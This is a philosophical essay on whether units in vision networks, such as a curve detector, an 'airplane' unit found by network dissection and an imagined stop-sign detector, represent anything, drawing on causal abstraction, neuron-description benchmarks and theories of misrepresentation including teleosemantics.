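The hand-labelling does need the word "curve", because Cammarata was judging whether an image contained one, and no pixel formula defined what he would accept. Some images he had labelled "unrelated" still activated the unit. When the researchers looked more closely, they found subtle curves in many of them and concluded that in these cases the unit was a "superhuman curve detector". This means that the unit was right and the person was wrong, which is a judgement that goes beyond any response rule. Calling an activation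 a "misfire" also implies a standard that the unit can fail to meet.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it may seem, because the pictures used to reveal the subtle curves would tend to show curves even if the original image had none. The researchers generated those pictures to activate the same earlier units that had influenced unit 379, and many of those units are themselves line and curve detectors. Labels from a second person would have been a more independent check.

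In the next layer, the researchers had to decide whether unit 406 detected a shape in the image or an object in the scene. It looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responded, confusingly, at two other angles. Cammarata and colleagues then found from photographs that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, and decided that it was better to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. They give it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be. Their view of what the unit represented changed even though its response rule stayed the same.

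### What is lost without the word

Suppose a researcher stops describing unit 379 as a "curve detector" and uses only the complete list of weights between the pixels and the unit. Her predictions improve because she can calculate the unit's exact activation for every image, including sudden changes that nobody would expect from a curve detector.

We can also use the list of weights to predict the unit's response to new images, but only one at a time. With the word "curve", we can predict its response to a whole class of images, because we expect almost any clear arc at the right angle to activate it, whatever the arc's colour. One could define this class in terms of pixels, so the generalisation doesn't require the unit to *refer* to curves. But the list of weights gives no reason to pick out this class from countless others.

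She loses more when she compares networks. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, though they call their evidence for such similarities anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reported them in a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image as square patches. Each curve detector in the transformer's second layer responds to one angle, and together they cover all angles. These networks have different weights and, in the transformer's case, a different architecture, so a list of weights for one doesn't describe the others. The word "curve" describes what their units have in common, although a shared word can hide differences. For example, a corner detector in the transformer's first layer responds to a corner that fits within one patch but not to the same corner split across several.

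The weights partly explain why unit 379 is useful, because they show that later units for circles, spirals and rounded surfaces use its output as one would expect. But they don't show why having such units helps a network classify photographs. To explain that, we have to add that wheels, cups and clocks have round outlines, which appear in photographs as arcs. Egan would include this fact in the ecological component of her theory, where she can mention curves without saying that the unit represents them.

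If the explanation leaves out the word "curve", it loses a property that connects many images, several networks and the objects in the scene. Whether it also loses content depends on whether we need to call the unit right or wrong.

### Causal abstraction

The hand-written units might match the learned ones on every drawing and still work differently inside, much as a speaker's behaviour can fit a grammar that doesn't guide it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose a stricter test based on *interventions*. To intervene on a system is to set some part of it to a chosen value and let the rest run as usual. A simpler algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if interventions on the two always have matching results. In symbols,

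τ(Run(N with i)) = Run(A with ω(i)),

where N is the network, A the algorithm and i any permitted intervention on the network. τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω does the same for interventions.

In their example, someone sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the relation within each pair (same or different) is the same for both pairs. Let x₁ and x₂ stand for the shapes (1 for a diamond, 0 for a circle), and let x₃ and x₄ stand for the faces (1 for a smile, 0 for a frown). The algorithm sets B₁ to 1 if x₁ = x₂ and to 0 otherwise, sets B₂ to 1 if x₃ = x₄ and to 0 otherwise, and answers "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

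A simplified version of their network has four units in its first layer:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

Later units calculate y, the difference between h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄ without its sign, and the answer is "yes" if y = 0. To translate, we say that B₁ is 1 when h₁ = h₂, and B₂ is 1 when h₃ = h₄. Now show the network two diamonds, a smile and a frown, and then intervene to make the faces count as the same:

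| | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | h₃ = 1, h₄ = 0, y = 1: "no" | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0: "no" |
| Faces set to "same" | h₃ = 0, h₄ = 0, y = 0: "yes" | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1: "yes" |

The results match here and for every other input. (Setting h₃ and h₄ both to 1 would break the match, but no input produces those values, so the definition excludes them.)

A second algorithm gives the same answers. It calculates D₁, whether the shapes match, but works out the answer D₂ directly from all four inputs without using D₁. If we match D₁ with h₁ and h₂, this algorithm fails the test, because changing h₁ can change the network's answer, but changing D₁ never changes the algorithm's. So causal abstraction can distinguish two rules that fit the same behaviour. It is a more precise version of Davies's idea that we should look for a shared cause inside the system.

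Trained networks are seldom this tidy. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on this task, they found the first algorithm in it only after rotating the space of activations, so that each variable matched a direction across many units. If we allow translations like this rotation, we need to decide how complicated they can be. If any reversible translation is acceptable, even a system that runs the second algorithm counts as running the first, because we can define B₂ as 1 whenever D₁ = D₂, and set it to 1 by rewriting the system so that D₂ copies D₁.

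Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that the problem is general. If a network solves a task, is large enough and loses almost no information between layers, then *every* algorithm for the task is an abstraction of it under some translation. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that the network implements all of these algorithms, rather than tighten their definition, because each algorithm gives us a way to control the network. However, Sutter and colleagues found the required interventions very hard to identify in practice.

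They think generalisation gives us a reason to prefer one algorithm. Suppose a child who has succeeded with shapes and faces also succeeds when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. The first algorithm predicts this if she can feed the arrows into the step that compared the faces. An algorithm we can find only through a contrived translation gives us little reason to expect her success. Linear translations, such as rotations, may be preferable because they stay close to how networks work, but Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction on translations to vary with the kind of system and what we want to explain. Causal abstraction therefore doesn't by itself pick out one rule as *the* rule a network follows.

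The curve detectors avoid the worst of this problem because the researchers studied the units as they found them. The rule for these detectors predicts the effect of intervening on the early curve units. Activating early units of similar orientation along an arc should activate the later unit, even if the image is blank, and activating the opposing ones should suppress it. Olah and colleagues accept a similar standard when they write that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

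Passing such a test would still not show that unit 379 refers to curves. The algorithm's variables have no meaning of their own, and Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have content. If x₃ and x₄ represent faces, then B₂ represents whether their expressions match, and setting B₂ to 0 for two smiling faces makes it misrepresent them. By the same reasoning, unit 379 represents an arc of brightness if pixels represent only brightness, and perhaps the rounded edge of an object if they represent a scene. As with the red unit in the test with colours and shapes, interventions can't show which of these it represents.

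### Reading weights without looking at images

Several recent studies have tried to learn more from the weights. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) mathematically breaks down the weights of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, without using any images. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) argues for new methods partly because the original circuit analysis worked less well in InceptionV1's later layers, where many units respond to several unrelated things.

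Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tested how much weights alone can explain. They trained a second model to approximate part of CLIP's computation with interpretable features, and read the connections between features from its weights. For each of 50 classes of image, they then replaced the activations of the ten features that seemed most important with their averages. Accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when they chose the features by weights alone, to 0.50 when they chose by how often connected features were active together, and to 0.22 when they used both. A large weight between two features matters little if few images activate both, and the weights don't show how many do.

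The names of classes are even harder to read from weights. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several small image classifiers as text, with no tools and no class names. One network had learnt CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. Claude correctly found that the weights divided the ten outputs into two groups, which were the vehicles and the animals. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, which left accuracy unchanged. Claude found the two groups in their new positions, but it named the classes by their usual order in CIFAR-10, and every pair that it interpreted was wrong. For example, it called output 2 "bird" when that output now stood for airplanes.

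In a network trained on satellite photographs, the language model gave the name "frog" to the output favoured by a feature that responds most to trees. Ahmed tested one language model and ran most conditions only once, so a better reader of weights might do better. But renumbering the outputs changes none of the sums that lead to them, and an output's number has no connection with what the pictures show. To name an output correctly, someone has to find out which pictures activate it and recognise what is in them.

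## An airplane detector and the evidence for calling it one

*Network dissection* names units automatically by comparing each unit's activity with labelled regions of pictures. Researchers have used it to label units as detectors of trees, snow and airplanes in networks not trained to recognise those things. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, had already reported that object detectors appear in networks trained only to classify scenes. Network dissection added a score for how well each unit matches its name.

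### From an activation map to a score

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of pictures with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. They ran the pictures through a network and recorded each unit's activation map, the grid of its activations across the picture. They enlarged the map to the size of the picture and kept only the positions where the activation was in the top 0.5% for that unit. Then they compared these positions with the region marked for a concept:

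IoU = (positions both active and marked) / (positions active, marked or both).

IoU stands for "intersection over union". In a map with the rows (0, 1, 2, 0), (1, 6, 7, 2), (0, 5, 8, 6) and (0, 0, 1, 2), a threshold of 4 leaves five positions active. If the last two positions of the second and third rows are marked "airplane", three of those four are active. The overlap is then 3, the union is 5 + 4 − 3 = 6, and the IoU is 3/6 = 0.5.

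The real calculation adds up the overlaps and unions over many pictures before dividing. If a second picture contains no airplane but has six active positions, the overlap stays at 3, the union grows to 12, and the score falls to 0.25. Bau and colleagues named each unit after its highest-scoring concept and counted it as a detector if that score was above 0.04.

### Unit 150

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a revised method to VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They raised the share of active positions to 1% and used a computer vision model to label image regions with concepts from a set of 1,825. Among the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, they found matches for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

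Unit 150 matched "airplane" with a score of 9.0%. The network's scene labels included "airfield", "hangar" and "runway" but not "airplane", and photographs of those scenes don't always contain an airplane.

The unit counts as active at 1% of positions by definition, so the highest possible score depends on how much of the pictures airplanes cover. If they covered 0.2%, even a unit that was active on every airplane would score only 0.2 / 1 = 20%. A score of 9% would then mean that the unit was active on about half of the airplane area, and that about nine tenths of its active area was outside airplanes. If airplanes covered 1%, the same score would mean that about a sixth of the airplane area was active and about a sixth of the active area was airplane, so a score of 9% does not mean that the unit is right 9% of the time.

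The score is still far above chance. A unit whose activity was unrelated to airplanes would score about 0.5% if airplanes covered 1% of positions, and less if they were rarer. The computer vision model that marked the regions was also unreliable, with an average score of only 23.4% on objects, so some of the mismatch may come from its errors. But since the method keeps the best of 1,825 matches for each unit, some units will score well partly by luck.

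The 4% threshold is harder to justify. In 2017, Bau and colleagues defended it by noting that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not which networks had more of them. That supports using the threshold to compare networks, but it doesn't show whether a particular unit should be called a detector.

Bau and colleagues also tested unit 150 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, two of which are airliners and warplanes. A threshold on the unit's highest activation separated these two classes from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on airplanes and on everything else, so random guessing gives 50%. This is good evidence that the unit's match with airplanes extends beyond the scene photographs.

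The unit could still be active mostly for photographs that don't show airplanes. Suppose both accuracies were 85.6% and the classes were equally common. Of 1,000 photographs, two would show airplanes, and the unit would probably pass the threshold for both, but also for about 144 of the other 998. Nearly 99% of the photographs above the threshold would show something else.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found this pattern in a unit of another network, AlexNet. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies. But 72 of the 1,241 butterfly photographs did not activate it at all. At the threshold that best separated butterflies from other things, more than 99% of the photographs above it showed something else. They found that the units with the highest network dissection scores for "bus" in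 three networks, including a VGG-16 trained on scenes, were no more selective. They suggest that such units respond to unknown features that are weakly correlated with an object.

Much of the 99% is due to how rare butterflies are in the collection, and the unit does distinguish them from other things fairly well. Gale and colleagues accept that how selective a "detector" must be is partly a question of terminology. But if we say the unit *represents* butterflies, more than terminology is at issue, because we would have to count almost all of its activations above that threshold as errors.

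### What removing units shows

In 2020, Bau and colleagues also tested what the units do for the network. They forced a unit's output to 0 without retraining and measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. For ski resorts, the four units whose removal reduced performance most were labelled as detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts (chance is 50%) |
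|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 units lowered accuracy over all 365 scenes only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. The researchers repeated the test for every scene, and removing a scene's 20 most important units reduced accuracy for that scene to 53.0% on average. They concluded that the units' detection of objects "is not spurious".

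The experiment shows that the network relies on a few units for each scene. It is weaker evidence that those units are named correctly, because Bau and colleagues ranked them by how much removing them reduced accuracy, and the accuracies would have been the same if every name had been wrong. The names matter only when we notice that we would expect a ski resort detector to rely on snow and mountains.

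The researchers also removed each unit individually, but they don't give the result for unit 150. A more direct test of its airplane label would be to remove it, perhaps with the other airplane units, and compare the network's accuracy on photographs of airfields with and without airplanes. If the unit helps by responding to airplanes, accuracy should fall mainly on the photographs that contain them.

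### Räz, Freiesleben and Duede

The philosopher Tim Räz discusses the airplane case in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023), where he treats a concept as an ability that requires neither mental states nor consciousness. He thinks network dissection provides evidence that networks learn relations between concepts, such as the relevance of airplanes to hangars. But he argues that we need human interpretation to say that the concept a network learned is *airplane*.

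One reason is that the method can only choose from its list of concepts. Räz compares this with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, that the best hypothesis on a list may be false because the true one isn't on it. People could look at the active regions instead, but a region has many correct descriptions. Where we see an airplane, the network may be responding to "a shiny tube with horizontal bars". Räz connects this with Quine's argument that what a word refers to is indeterminate. In a similar case from the 2017 study, network dissection labelled a unit "crosswalk" and a person labelled it "horizontal lines".

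A longer list helps with the first problem. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) tests annotations not limited to a fixed set of concepts. On a scene classifier, labels based on them scored 0.184 in one range of activations, compared with 0.192 for labels based on human annotations. But no list can help with the second problem, since adding "shiny tube" only adds another name for the same region. Räz recommends combining methods with different weaknesses and testing them on artificial pictures whose parts researchers have labelled in advance.

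Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, is more sceptical. He accepts that networks may learn some human concepts but doubts that single units store them. On his account, a unit represents a concept only if it is active for instances of the concept and removing it takes away the concept's contribution to the network's predictions. He uses "represent" in the sense that the variable *m* represents mass in Newton's law of gravity, so his standard doesn't require the network to have beliefs either.

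Freiesleben argues that the evidence meets neither requirement. Even the best examples in the 2017 study had scores of about 30%, and he finds no justification for the 4% threshold. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". In a follow-up study from 2018, removing units reduced accuracy for the affected class by only about 8% on average. He also cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who found that discouraging units during training from specialising in particular classes can improve a network's performance.

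Defenders have a good reply to the low scores, which is that the highest possible score can be well below 100%. The 2020 removals, which Freiesleben doesn't discuss, also did much more damage than the ones he cites. However, the large losses came from removing four or 20 units together, so they support the view that the network relies on a small group of units, while Freiesleben is disputing claims about single units. The 37 airplane units could be duplicates, in which case removing one would have little effect even if each represented airplanes. Freiesleben could answer that the group, rather than any single unit, would then have the concept's functional role.

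Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, asks how much of a network we can interpret. A model is *fine-grained* if we can say what most of its parts stand for in the world, as with the variables in a simple regression, and *highly idealized* if we can't, as with a model that represents flowing liquid as points on a grid. Duede accepts that a network's inputs and outputs stand for things in the world, but finds no good reason to believe that its inner units and weights do. He objects to the common argument that later layers combine simple concepts into complex ones, because it assumes that the units have concepts to combine. He adds that retraining a network could change what every unit contributes, so any content a unit had would be highly contingent.

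Duede doesn't discuss network dissection, and unit 150 is compatible with his main claim. One interpretable unit, or even a few dozen, would not make a network of thousands of units fine-grained. His point about retraining seems weaker to me, because a state can have a content even if it might easily have had a different one or none, just as the word "airplane" could have meant something else.

Defenders can also cite the 2017 study against the suspicion that people could find concepts in any part of a network. Bau and colleagues rotated the space of activations in one layer, replacing its 256 units with random mixtures of them. A compensating change in the next layer would leave the network's outputs unchanged, yet the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units. So the matches depend on something training did to the units, though the experiment doesn't show that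 the names are correct.

### Three labels for one pattern of responses

Suppose we test unit 150 on four new pictures, and it is active for the first three. This invented example shows how different labels can fit the same responses. The last three columns show how we would judge each response if the unit represents an airplane, an airplane-like shape, or an airfield.

| Picture | Unit | Airplane | Airplane-like shape | Airfield |
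|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner on a runway | Active | Right | Right | Right |
| Airliner in a clear sky | Active | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Airplane-shaped kite over a beach | Active | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Empty runway | Inactive | Right | Right | Wrong |

In ordinary photographs, airplanes, airplane-like shapes and airfields often occur together, so a high score for one tends to come with a high score for the others. The published results help slightly to distinguish these possibilities. The active positions overlap with airplanes, so the unit is probably not responding only to tarmac. The ImageNet result shows that the unit also responds to airplanes in photographs not chosen for their scenes, although some of those photographs may show airports.

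Artificial pictures would help more. A researcher could paste airplanes onto beaches and remove them from runways, then do the same with kites. This would give us a better response rule, but we still could not decide between "airplane" and "airplane-like shape", just as we could not decide between red surfaces and red light from the tests on the red unit. To decide, we would need a theory of what makes a response an error.

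"Airfield" differs from the other two labels because it concerns how later layers use the unit. Later layers could use a unit as a cue for airfields even if it responded only to airplanes, because a photograph with an airplane in it is more likely to show an airfield. If activating the unit raised the score for "airfield", this would support the label "cue for airfields" without counting against "airplane". We have to choose between the two labels only if we want a single condition under which the activation is correct.

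### How well descriptions predict activations

Newer methods produce free-text descriptions, often using a language model, and researchers have begun to test how good these descriptions are. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) argue that a description should approximate the function from the input to the unit's activation. They therefore judge a description by how well it works as a rough response rule.

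To show how easily a test can go wrong, they use an imaginary unit and six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active only for the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". But "animal" also fits those three pictures, so people who see only them would rate it as a perfect label. IoU takes all six pictures into account and gives "animal" 3 / 6 = 0.5 and "pet" 1. They examined 18 measures, and only five, including IoU and correlation, reliably gave lower scores to labels that were too broad or too narrow. Network dissection uses IoU, so its measure is sound, though this doesn't settle whether its 4% threshold is right.

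The results on real units are modest. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) took 100 units from each of two networks trained on ImageNet and had people mark which pictures fitted each description. They measured the correlation between these marks and the activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relation. The best of five methods averaged 0.19, which corresponds to less than 4% of the variation in activation. Only this method was designed to explain the whole range of a unit's activations. Two methods based on large language models did worse.

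Network dissection did not reach this stage. In an earlier round, judged by a model, it scored 0.12 on one network and 0.03 on the other. The researchers note that its list of concepts lacks the animal species needed for ImageNet networks, and that it might do better on networks trained on scenes, such as the one containing unit 150. The people marking the pictures made mistakes about 13% of the time, which lowers the correlation, especially for rare concepts.

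Another way to test a description is to generate pictures from it. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, describe a unit whose most activating pictures suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Only 26% of the pictures generated from the first description activated the unit strongly, compared with 98% for the second. Across units near the end of the network ResNet-50, their method averaged 86%, the best earlier method 58% and network dissection 45%. Some of this advantage is expected, because their method uses the same kind of test to discard bad descriptions.

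An average of 86% is compatible with a correlation of 0.19 because the two tests detect different mistakes. Pictures generated from the label "dog" would all activate the imaginary pet unit, even though the label leaves out cats. Generated pictures can therefore show that a description is enough to activate a unit, but not that it covers everything that activates it.

*Letting the neural code speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for the monkey visual system, using computer models of individual neurons. For 96.1% of the neurons in one visual area, pictures generated from short descriptions produced stronger responses than 95% of natural images did. These descriptions also leave something out, since the researchers found that the information matched neural activity less closely once it was put into words.

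In some tests, a language model predicts the activations from the description. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports predictions consistent with the real activations in the examples it displays. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a version in which the language model never sees the pictures and writes an explanation from captions of small patches, such as a grassy field or a cloudy sky, and the activation for each. The explanation therefore cannot include anything the captions leave out, such as the exact spacing of a texture.

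### From a best match to a content

The label "airplane" that network dissection gives a unit summarizes correlations. It means that, of the concepts on the list, airplanes overlapped most with the unit's strongest activity in a certain set of pictures. The label is too loose to be a response rule, because we could not use it to calculate any of the unit's activations.

The IoU score is not yet a reference rule either. It stays the same if the active region and the airplane region are swapped, but reference isn't symmetric, since the word "airplane" refers to airplanes and they don't refer to the word. A mismatch between the regions lowers the score, but the score doesn't show whether the unit made a mistake or has the wrong label.

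Bau and colleagues also used the method to label units in a network that *generates* pictures. Removing 20 "tree" units from a network that draws churches reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3%. These units can't be detecting trees, because they are active before there is a picture to look at. A unit can therefore get the same kind of score whether it responds to an object or helps produce it. To tell which, we need to know where the unit is in the network and what happens when we change it.

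A researcher can stipulate a reference rule under which unit 150's activation at a position refers to an airplane there. The evidence supports "airplane" better than "lamp", but it supports "airplane-like shape" about as well.

Bau and colleagues go further in describing an attack on the scene classifier. Changes too small to see made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. They say the attack "fooled" the network by increasing the activity of detectors for beds and sofas where there were none. If "bed" is only a summary of correlations, the attack produced a picture in which a usual correlation failed. We can call the bed detector's activity an error only if we treat "bed" as a content with a correctness condition.

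## A stop-sign detector that is fooled, and what makes its response an error

A few bits of coloured tape on a stop sign can make an image classifier miss it, though people still recognise it at once. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever discuss such cases using an imaginary network called StopSignDetector. Engineers train it on photographs that people have sorted by whether they show a stop sign, and a light blinks when the network responds.

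Suppose the network's output ranges from 0 to 1, and the light blinks when the output is above 0.5. An ordinary stop sign gives 0.97. The same sign with stickers gives 0.02, so the light stays off. A round red-and-white advertisement gives 0.91, and the light blinks. Most people would say the network misread both the stickered sign and the advertisement.

### Whose error it is

The response rule contains no such mistake. It gives 0.02 for the pixels of the stickered sign. A damaged chip could make the device depart from the rule, but here the device did every multiplication and addition correctly. To call the output wrong is to say that the light *should* have blinked, and the rule specifies only when it does blink. That criticism therefore depends on a correctness condition, for example that blinking is correct if and only if the photograph shows a stop sign.

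Geiger and colleagues reach a similar result from their definition of causal abstraction. One simple model of the detector blinks if and only if there is a stop sign. Another blinks if and only if the photograph has *property S*, Cappelen and Dever's name for whatever complicated pattern in the pixels the network responds to. The S model fits the network perfectly, while the stop-sign model fails for the stickers and the advertisement. Strictly speaking, then, the network implements only the S model, so none of its responses count as misrepresentation.

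To count a response as an error, we have to prefer the less accurate model. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might prefer it because it is simpler, or because a larger system treats some responses as errors and tends to correct them. The finished detector never corrects itself, however many signs it misses, but engineers who collected its misses and retrained it would form such a system with it.

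One could reply that the error lies only in how people use the device. Steve, one of the two speakers in the online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, says that a classifier that labels a raccoon "cat" misrepresents it only because *we* think it should pick out real cats. He compares this with a false sentence in Wikipedia, which misrepresents things only through its readers. Egan, who treats content as a gloss, could give much the same answer. The reply also explains why the same response can be an error in one use and not in another. If a road authority used the detector to find signs that a car's camera would miss, it would need the light to stay dark in front of a stickered sign.

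Cappelen and Dever consider a related position, which they call the No-Content-Just-Evidence view. It holds that a blink has no content but is evidence of a stop sign, as dark clouds are evidence of rain. They object that we then need a reason to expect property S and stop signs to occur together in new photographs. Training does not obviously provide one, since two networks trained on the same photographs can learn to respond to different properties.

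This objection seems too strong. Engineers can test the detector on photographs not used in training, and a high score would be good evidence that it is reliable on similar photographs, though not on stickered signs. Cappelen and Dever admit that their case is inconclusive, but conjecture that a satisfactory theory of such reliability would come close to being a theory of content. Someone who treats the detector's response only as evidence, without content, must also accept that the detector never literally misreads anything, just as clouds make no mistake when we expect rain from them and none comes.

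### The disjunction problem

If the error is the detector's own, something must make its blink represent stop signs. The simplest proposal is that stop signs cause it to blink. The philosopher Jerry Fodor found a problem with proposals of this kind, and Landau and Keren (2026) apply it to machine learning in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. The advertisement also causes a blink. If a state represents whatever causes it, the blink means "stop sign or advertisement of this sort", and blinking at the advertisement is correct. Every apparent false alarm adds another item to the content, so no blink ever counts as an error. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem* because the content becomes a list joined by "or".

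Misses cause the opposite problem. Because the stickered sign does not make the light blink, the content narrows to "stop sign without such stickers". If we make both adjustments for every photograph, we get back to property S. Landau and Keren add that the causal chain from an object to an internal state has many links, including the light the object reflects, and that we cannot tell from causation alone which link the state represents.

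*Informational* theories replace causation with information, of the kind smoke carries about fire. Fred Dretske holds that a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that this would rule out misrepresentation if representing were just carrying information. The blink in front of the advertisement would fail to carry the information that there was a stop sign, rather than carry false information.

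Weaker notions of information leave room for error. Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, consider a theory on which a belief has a certain content precisely when the two are positively correlated. Misrepresentation is then obviously possible, because a positive correlation can have exceptions. Here are some invented results for 100 photographs:

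| Photographs | Number | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop signs | 40 | Blinks |
| Stop signs with stickers | 10 | Stays off |
| Advertisements | 5 | Blinks |
| Everything else | 45 | Stays off |

The light matches the presence of a stop sign in 85 of the 100 cases, a clear positive correlation with 15 errors, but it matches property S in all 100. *Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Our uncertainty about the light is 0.993 bits before we know anything about the photograph and averages 0.596 bits once we know whether it shows a stop sign, so the mutual information is 0.993 − 0.596 = 0.397 bits. For property S it is the full 0.993 bits, because S determines whether the light blinks. A theory that selects the best match will therefore select S, and the 15 cases will no longer count as errors.

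In *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, Heemskerk (2024) chooses the item in the environment that has the most mutual information with a state, but only from a restricted list. The state's function limits the list to things that could help explain a capacity of the whole system, such as recognising objects on a road. If the candidates are stop signs and advertisements, stop signs are chosen because they have 0.397 bits of mutual information with the state, compared with 0.06 for advertisements. The function, not the amount of information, excludes the candidate "stop sign without stickers or advertisement of this sort".

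### What the detector is for

*Teleosemantics* explains content in terms of functions like the heart's. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits its first full formulation to a 1984 book by Ruth Millikan. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps to explain why animals with hearts survived and had offspring. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops fails to perform it. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating something and fail to do so. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of neurons that natural selection favoured because their activity correlated with edges, and which misrepresent when they fire without an edge.

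John, the other speaker in the dialogue, concludes that interpretability researchers should look at what training optimised an activation for as well as what it does. This helps with property S, because training compared the detector's output with people's labels and never with S, which is only the property the weights ended up detecting. If the stickered sign had been among the training photographs with the label "stop sign", an output of 0.02 would have counted as an error of −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, and training would have changed the weights to reduce it.

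Teleosemantic theories disagree about how to state a representation's content. Some emphasise the part of a system that produces the representation, and others the part that uses it (Harding 2023, *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*). Millikan emphasises use. If a car brakes whenever the light blinks, and the designers kept this arrangement because it made cars stop where they should, the blink represents that there is a stop sign, because only then does the braking achieve its purpose. Karen Neander emphasises what the producer can tell apart. In her view, a toad's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, even though the toad needs food. By analogy, the blink would represent a certain look, such as a red octagon with white letters. The detector's response to the stickered sign would be an error if the sign still had that look.

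Neander's answer fits the network's abilities better, but it is unstable because the more closely we match the content to what the detector can tell apart, the closer we get to property S and the fewer of its responses count as errors. Cameron Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* describes this tension between definite contents and the possibility of error as persistent in theories based on an agent's past.

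A reader of the dialogue objects to using functions at all, because people can be right or wrong about whether something is a star or a comet even if it never mattered to their ancestors' survival. The reader suggests using predictions instead. Someone who takes a cow for a horse at night is mistaken if she confidently expects to see a horse when she points a flashlight at it. The detector makes no further predictions, so by this standard it makes no error, though a car that used the detector's blink to predict its next view of the road might.

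Shea also appeals to functions, but derives them from a wider range of histories. A system has a *task function* if it robustly produces some outcome and natural selection, learning or a similar process has stabilised that behaviour. An internal state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition helps to explain how the system performs the task. During training, the detector sorted photographs successfully because its activations correlated with stop signs, so they represent stop signs. Misrepresentation explains failure, as in Shea's example of patients with delusions, whose lives go badly partly because they radically misrepresent the world.

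Cappelen and Dever start from theories of human language and remove what applies only to humans. On Saul Kripke's account of names, speakers today can refer to Aristotle because a chain of uses connects them to him, even if much of what they believe about him is false. Cappelen and Dever apply a similar idea to SmartCredit, an imaginary network trained on old credit cases that human assessors had scored. In their view, its output means "high risk" because of this history, and no study of its internal computations would reveal that meaning. On the same view, StopSignDetector's blink would be about stop signs because the network was trained on photographs and labels that came from people dealing with stop signs.

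The table extends these theories to the detector, which only Cappelen and Dever discuss.

| Theory | What the blink represents | Is the dark light an error for the stickered sign? | Facts about training it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best informational match | Property S | No | None |
| Heemskerk | A stop sign, if the system's capacity is recognising objects on roads | Yes | None |
| Millikan | What must be there for the blink's user to succeed | Yes, if the user is the braking system | Which uses training or design preserved, and why |
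| Neander | A look, such as a red octagon with white letters | Yes, if the look survives | Which looks training made the network respond to |
| Shea | The condition that explains success, a stop sign | Yes | What the feedback rewarded |
| Cappelen and Dever | What the training examples came from, stop signs | Yes | Where the photographs and labels came from |

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains the content of states in a system that already uses them, but not how such a system first arises. When training starts, the detector's weights are random and its output guides nothing. A teleosemantic theory may therefore assign a content to the finished detector without identifying when in training it acquired one.

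### Two networks with the same weights

Imagine that a fault in a computer fills a block of memory with random numbers, and that they happen to be exactly the detector's weights. This is hardly possible in practice. A network with only 100 weights, each with 256 possible values, already has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible settings. The example adapts one by Donald Davidson, in which lightning strikes a swamp and produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person, called Swampman. (A copy of the trained detector's file would be a different case, because training would still explain why the copy has the weights it has.)

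Both networks give 0.02 for the stickered sign. They have the same response rule, respond to the same property S and would do equally well in any test. But for Millikan and Neander, the chance network has no function that it could fail to perform, so it makes no error when its light stays off. Cappelen and Dever's theory relies on training examples to connect a network's blink with stop signs, and the chance network has none.

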